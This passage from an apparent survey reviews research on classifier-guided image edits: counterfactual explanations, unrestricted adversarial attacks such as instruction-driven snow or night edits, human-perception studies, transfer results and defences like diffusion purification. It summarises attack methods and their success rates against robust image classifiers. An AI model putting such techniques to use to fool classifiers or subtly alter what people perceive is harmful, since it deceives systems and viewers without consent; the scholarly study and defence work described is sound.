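Jeanneret and colleagues' own tests suggest that this happens. They compared smile edits before and after a final pass through the diffusion model. The edits changed about the same number of facial attributes on average (3.48 before and 3.43 after), but the changes matched the natural correlations between attributes much better after the pass, with the error falling from 3.05 to 1.68. They conclude that the generative model captures the dependencies between attributes. This makes a face more plausible and improves the usual scores, but some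 visible changes may not reflect anything in the classifier.

Zeng and colleagues found that the classifier and the generator push in opposing directions at times throughout the process, and more often towards the end. At each step, they split the classifier's push into a part along the flow model's direction of travel and a part at right angles to it. If the first part points backwards, they weaken it, more strongly the more directly the two directions oppose each other. Removing the backward part altogether lowered the flip rate for smiles from 99.6% to 95.6%, while keeping all of it worsened the FID from 2.18 to 4.47. So some edits need the classifier to push against the generator, but weakening that push can make the images more natural.

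### Designs that answer the criticism

Wang and colleagues edit videos using only the target classifier's gradient to choose the edit, without a target name or a robust helper. Their generator starts from random noise and the first frame of the original video. They first adjust the noise until the generator approximately reproduces the original. They then adjust it further to raise the classifier's probability for the target, while penalising changes to the video's colours.

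In one test, the classifier had to recognize which way an object was moving, which can't be determined from a single frame. The edited videos showed the object moving in the target direction. The method also changed facial expressions for an emotion classifier with 98.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the classifier doesn't need to be robust for the method to work. But for human actions, Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier, so that test is less informative about ordinary classifiers.

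The method is computationally demanding because the gradient must pass back through as many as 15 denoising steps, and the generator needs further training on videos like those being edited. Wang and colleagues call the explanations faithful because only the target classifier guides the search. That removes two outside influences, but the generator still determines which videos the search can reach and which features change together.

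**Pruned gradients.** Luu and colleagues also avoid a robust helper. They compute a map of the regions that matter most for the original category, keep the target classifier's gradient there and set it to zero elsewhere. The pruned gradient still raises the target's probability, at least for a small step. If u is the full direction and v the pruned one, then

cos(angle between u and v) = ‖v‖ / ‖u‖

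so the angle is below 90 degrees whenever anything remains. If the selected region holds a quarter of the squared length of u, the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60 degrees. Progress is slower, so the method takes more steps, and these build up a larger change inside the region.

An edit restricted to a selected region can't reveal that the classifier uses a cue outside it. Boreiko and colleagues found a classifier that recognizes apples partly by a watermark in the corner, and a mask around the apple would keep the edit from showing this. Luu and colleagues also give the target category to the diffusion model as text, so Wang and colleagues' objection to prompts applies to their method too.

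Oueslati and colleagues' diffusion model has a concept bottleneck. It predicts the category only from its built-in concepts, so switching one on or off changes both the prediction and the picture. They report that on CelebA their edits flip the prediction at least as often as those of methods with a separate classifier for noisy pictures, and stay closer to the original.

This makes the edit easy to interpret, but it explains only the built-in classifier, so examining an existing network requires another method. Training also requires images labelled with the concepts. If "watermark" isn't one of the labelled concepts, the user can't switch it on or off.

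**Paths through a robust feature space.** Zaher and colleagues return to a robust network but use it only to measure distance. They start with the original picture and a real example of the target category, and use a generative adversarial network to fill in a path of pictures between them. They then adjust the path to minimize

E = ½ Σ_i Σ_k (w_k / δt) ‖h_k(x_{i+1}) − h_k(x_i)‖²

where x_i is the i-th picture on the path, h_k the activity at layer k of the robust network, w_k a weight that corrects for the size of the layer, and δt one divided by the number of steps. Squaring the distances penalizes sudden jumps. With ten steps, one layer, a weight of 1 and a total distance of 1, ten equal steps give E = 0.5, while a single jump gives E = 5. The shortest such path is called a geodesic.

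Next, Zaher and colleagues let the end of the path move and add the target classifier's loss, with a weight that grows over time. Periodically, they replace the end with the picture on the path that is closest to the original but already has the target label. This moves the edit back towards the original while keeping the target label. They report better results on three datasets than other methods that search a generator's inputs.

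Starting from a real example reduces the risk of ending at an adversarial image. But much of the target's appearance then comes from that example, and the robust network shapes the path, so the target classifier may mainly determine where the path stops. This seems to me to make it harder than in Wang and colleagues' design to tell how much of an edit comes from the classifier, even if the images are better.

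### A cue that real photographs confirmed

Testing a suspected cue without the generator is the clearest way to find out whether a classifier responds to it. Jeanneret and colleagues did this with the CelebA-HQ smile classifier. Many of their edits towards "smiling" gave people higher cheekbones and redder cheeks, so they suspected that the classifier used these as signs of a smile.

The classifier labelled a photograph of a person with high cheekbones "smiling", although the person wasn't smiling. Red make-up on the cheeks made the classifier more confident. Edits from "young" to "old" often added a frown, and one person could change the classifier's label from "young" to "old" by frowning.

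These demonstrations used individual people, so they don't show how often the classifier makes such mistakes. High cheekbones are related to smiling, since smiling lifts the cheeks, but a person can have them without smiling. No diffusion model, prompt or robust helper had altered the photographs, so the wrong answer came from the classifier itself. The edits had provided a clue about where to look, which is useful even when nobody can say how much of each edit came from the classifier.

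## Can guided edits deceive classifiers or people?

The person who changed a classifier's answer from "young" to "old" by frowning deceived it without any image editing, but a viewer would hardly have been fooled. An edit deceives a classifier if the classifier's answer changes while people still see the original category, and it deceives people if it changes what they see. These aims conflict because altering the features people use to recognize an animal helps deceive people, but deceiving the classifier requires that people still recognize the original animal.

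### Dropping the norm limit

Adversarial training protects a classifier only against changes up to a certain size. An attacker can get around it with larger changes that people disregard, such as new colours or snow. A tint that shifts every pixel value by 64 grey levels is 16 times the L-infinity limit of 4 levels common in ImageNet training, but people still recognise a car when its colour changes from red to blue.

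Researchers call such pictures unrestricted adversarial examples, or semantic ones if the change is something people can name, such as the weather. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a definition. It starts with a photograph that has one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and an edit that no pixel norm limits. The edited picture must then meet three conditions:

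- People's most common label for it is the same as before.
- The classifier gives a different label.
- People rate it as about equally likely to be unmodified as original photographs.

Many recent attacks use diffusion models to keep the picture plausible. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes an attack that follows the classifier's gradient towards a wrong label after each denoising step, then mixes in a noisy version of a reference picture. Visual counterfactuals are made in a similar way, but they should show features of the target category. In an attack, those features would give people a reason to agree with the classifier.

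### Attacks by written instruction

*Instruct2Attack* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs with instructions such as "make it in snow". Its diffusion model takes a photograph and an instruction, and many different snowy pictures would satisfy both. The attack adjusts how strongly each part of the picture follows the photograph and the instruction to search for a version that the classifier gets wrong. A limit on the LPIPS distance keeps the result similar to the original.

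The experiment used 5,000 ImageNet photographs with five instructions each. Four instructions were the same for every photograph (night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photo), and GPT-4 wrote the fifth to suit the picture. The table shows the accuracy of two kinds of network when the attacker had full access to them.

| Network | Training | Unedited | AutoAttack, L-infinity 4/255 | Instruction attack |
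| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-L | Standard | 85.06% | 0% | 8.40% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.92% | 59.56% | 4.98% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Standard | 83.62% | 0% | 9.32% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.02% | 58.48% | 4.95% |

The adversarially trained Swin-L was the strongest ImageNet model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. In a test on 500 photographs, an ordinary snow edit left the standard Swin-L's accuracy at 82.4%, but accuracy was only 8.8% when the attack selected the snowy picture, so snow alone didn't cause the errors.

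The robust networks did slightly worse than the standard ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because the edited pictures lie on the data manifold, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural pictures. Another possibility is that a robust network's aligned gradients lead the search towards snowy pictures in which the object itself has changed, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers. Accuracy against the original label can't distinguish these from real mistakes.

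When Liu and colleagues loosened the LPIPS limit, their attack became stronger but image quality fell. A standard ResNet-18's accuracy dropped from 15.6% to 0.2%, while the FID rose from 34.7 to 82.3 and some edits no longer followed the instruction properly.

### What people notice, and what they still see

Fazlija and colleagues ran six published attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the attacker had full access to it. They then asked 346 people to rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person rated 50 originals and 50 successful edits from one attack. The last two columns show how often those edits also fooled standard networks that the attack had not used.

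| Attack | Method | Success rate | Rating, edited | Rating, originals | Fooled standard ResNet-50 | Fooled standard Swin-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 25.5% | 12.6% |
| NCF | recolours regions from a palette of real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 34.4% | 8.6% |
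| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 73.4% | 63.7% |

None of the attacks met the third condition. Fazlija and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.2 points between edited and original pictures, but the smallest difference was 1.1. Participants had practised spotting edited pictures and knew to look for them, so casual viewers would probably notice less.

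*IDATA* (2026) nevertheless says that unrestricted attacks are harder to notice than attacks under a pixel norm. The ratings don't directly contradict this, because Fazlija and colleagues didn't run a norm-limited attack for comparison. But the ratings show that dropping the norm hasn't made edits hard to spot.

Automatic measures of realism ranked the attacks in almost the reverse order of people's judgments. NCF, which people found easiest to spot, had the best score on a distance similar to FID (147, where lower is better), while AdvPP had the worst (1,865). Sample size may explain part of this, since such distances tend to be higher with fewer pictures, and AdvPP succeeded on only about 240 photographs, compared with more than 2,700 for NCF. The mismatch is still a reason to distrust a good FID as evidence that an edit looks untouched.

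The ratings don't test the first condition. Participants judged whether someone had modified a picture, not what it showed, so nobody knows what share of these edits people would still give the original label. Someone can notice a strange red tint and still see a lizard. ACA is the most doubtful case. Its edits fooled the other networks most often, but Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object abstractly. If people can't recognize the object either, the networks' errors are much less surprising.

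Older studies collected labels from people, but for easier pictures. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), at least two of three viewers named the correct category for 98.7% of the pictures when the attack altered a generator's style inputs, and for 99.7% when it altered the noise inputs. The study used only 12 categories, mostly kinds of scene. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (2021) reports 93.5% success with human viewers for distorted digits.

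Majority votes can also hide disagreement. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), all five viewers agreed on a label for only about half of the pictures of digits and faces. We can't infer much from any of these percentages about ImageNet photographs edited with a diffusion model.

### Models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who lacks access to the target classifier can design the edit on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. According to *IDATA*, norm-limited perturbations often transfer poorly because they overfit the substitute's decision boundaries.

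Liu and colleagues used an instruction attack to edit pictures with one network, then tested them on others. Unseen standard networks still classified 57.15% of the edited pictures correctly on average, compared with 54.71% under StAdv, an older attack that bends parts of the picture. Between adversarially trained networks, the instruction attack transferred much better than StAdv, reducing accuracy to 39.90%, compared with 60.75% for StAdv.

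In the most successful case Liu and colleagues highlight, edits made with Swin-L left a ResNet-18 with 17.42% accuracy. They call this an 82.58% success rate, but that figure is the error rate, so it includes any photographs the ResNet-18 would have misclassified without an attack.

Fazlija and colleagues found far less transfer with an attack designed to transfer. The attack used several substitute networks, without access to the robust ResNet-50, and fooled that network with only 108 of the 2,966 photographs (3.6%). Viewers rated those 108 edits at −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, and the originals at 0.49. Transfer rates evidently depend heavily on the attack, the networks used to create the edits, and the network being attacked.

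### How alignment hinders the attack

In the earlier 101-pixel example, no label-preserving edit can deceive the aligned model, because only the meaningful pixel affects its score. Real robust classifiers are only partly aligned, but edits guided by them can also change what people see. The edits that moved about 90% of people's answers off the original category in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment would be useless for deceiving only a classifier. The fine-grained edits made with a standard network don't have this drawback, but robust classifiers resist them much better than standard ones do.

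An attacker facing a robust classifier needs a kind of change that the classifier responds to and people disregard. Recolouring seems to be one. NCF fooled the robust ResNet-50 with 92.2% of the photographs. An attack that only recolours a picture leaves many of its outlines intact, which helps to preserve the category when following the gradient alone would not.

Using a robust network as the substitute has the same drawback. Gaziv and colleagues found that an edit's effect on the guide carried over more closely to a second network of the same type when both were robust. The effect also carried over to people. If robust networks share visible features of a category, an edit that changes those features should transfer well between them, but partly because it changes the image's category.

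### Defences

DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to each incoming picture, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to the classifier. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a standard Swin-L behind DiffPure had 81.40% accuracy on unedited pictures and 81.02% under AutoAttack, but only 55.18% under the instruction attack. An edit such as fallen snow is plausible in a photograph, so the diffusion model is unlikely to remove it.

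Those figures are for an attacker who ignores the defence. Liu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which takes the purification step into account, on 200 photographs with the snow instruction. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers defended by DiffPure.

| Classifier | Unedited | Adaptive pixel attack (PGD) | Instruction attack, not adaptive | Instruction attack, adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
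| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 44.0% | 43.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0% | 56.0% | 52.5% | 9.0% |
| Swin-B | 80.0% | 68.5% | 52.0% | 20.5% |

Purification thus defends fairly well against pixel noise but poorly against an attacker who knows about it and can change the weather in an image. Liu and colleagues suggest adding semantic edits to the training data, but they present this as a possible use of their method, not as a tested defence.

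Another option is to screen pictures before classifying them. Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to rate each picture on the same scale as the human participants. It gave negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the edits from four attacks, but to only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

GPT-4o raised few false alarms, rating 95.8% of the originals positively, but Fazlija and colleagues had removed photographs with filters, watermarks and other visible modifications from the collection. Many innocent pictures on the internet have been filtered, and a screen for modifications would probably flag a lot of them.

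Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate which label a machine would give to an adversarial picture, and suggested that people could help defend against attacks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and networks, which varied a lot between participants and pictures. Agreement fell nearly to chance when they controlled the choice of pictures and the available answers. Human review may still catch a visibly odd picture, but asking people to guess the machine's label doesn't look like a reliable defence.

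### From the laboratory to everyday pictures

Dujmović and colleagues attribute much of the remaining agreement to people having only a few answers to choose from and making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The same concern applies to Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, in which people chose among nine animals, though less to Veerabadran and colleagues' test with alternating questions. Choosing "crab" from a short list is weaker evidence than reporting a crab unprompted.

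In advertising, the 52% agreement at 2 grey levels would mean 520,000 choices in a million instead of 500,000, which could matter to a company. But this applies only if viewers would otherwise split evenly between two nearly identical pictures. The participants also judged which picture looked more like a cat or a truck, not which product they wanted. A customer's existing preference is a much stronger reason to choose a product than a faint pattern in the photograph.

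Subtle perturbations left the main subject recognizable, so these experiments give no reason to think that an invisible edit to a news photograph could make readers see a different event. Gaziv and colleagues' larger edits did change the subject that many viewers saw, but those viewers saw a 224 × 224 pixel image for only 200 milliseconds. A news reader has more time and usually a caption. Someone who wants to fake a news photograph can also replace the subject with ordinary editing software, without a robust classifier.

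Screening luggage or medical scans is closer to the experiments because a person sorts pictures into a few categories, and small increases in error can be serious. But the experiments mostly used pictures of animals and everyday objects, and the participants weren't trained screeners. Screeners also look for rare targets, and an attacker would need access to the pictures before screeners see them. The results justify testing screening tasks directly, but can't be used to estimate their error rates.

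Veerabadran and colleagues say they did not directly test practical implications. They are concerned about scale because, although the effect on any one person is small, a program can automatically produce targeted perturbations for a very large audience, and viewers may mistake them for noise. They suggest an attack might make a photograph of a politician look more like a cat or a dog, and leave open whether an attack could make the politician look more trustworthy. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for general readers, also describe the question as one about controlled testing conditions.

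None of these studies documents anyone using such edits on the public outside research, and the human experiments don't test a defence for viewers. A purification step could perhaps remove faint perturbations before a picture appears on a screen, but it would be less effective against edits that look like natural features, as it was against snow.

Gaziv and colleagues warn that their findings could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent, and they call for work on defences. They also name potential benefits, including enriching perception with people's consent, improving mental health and speeding up visual learning. Talbot and colleagues have since found some support for faster visual learning in their lessons on moths and skin lesions.
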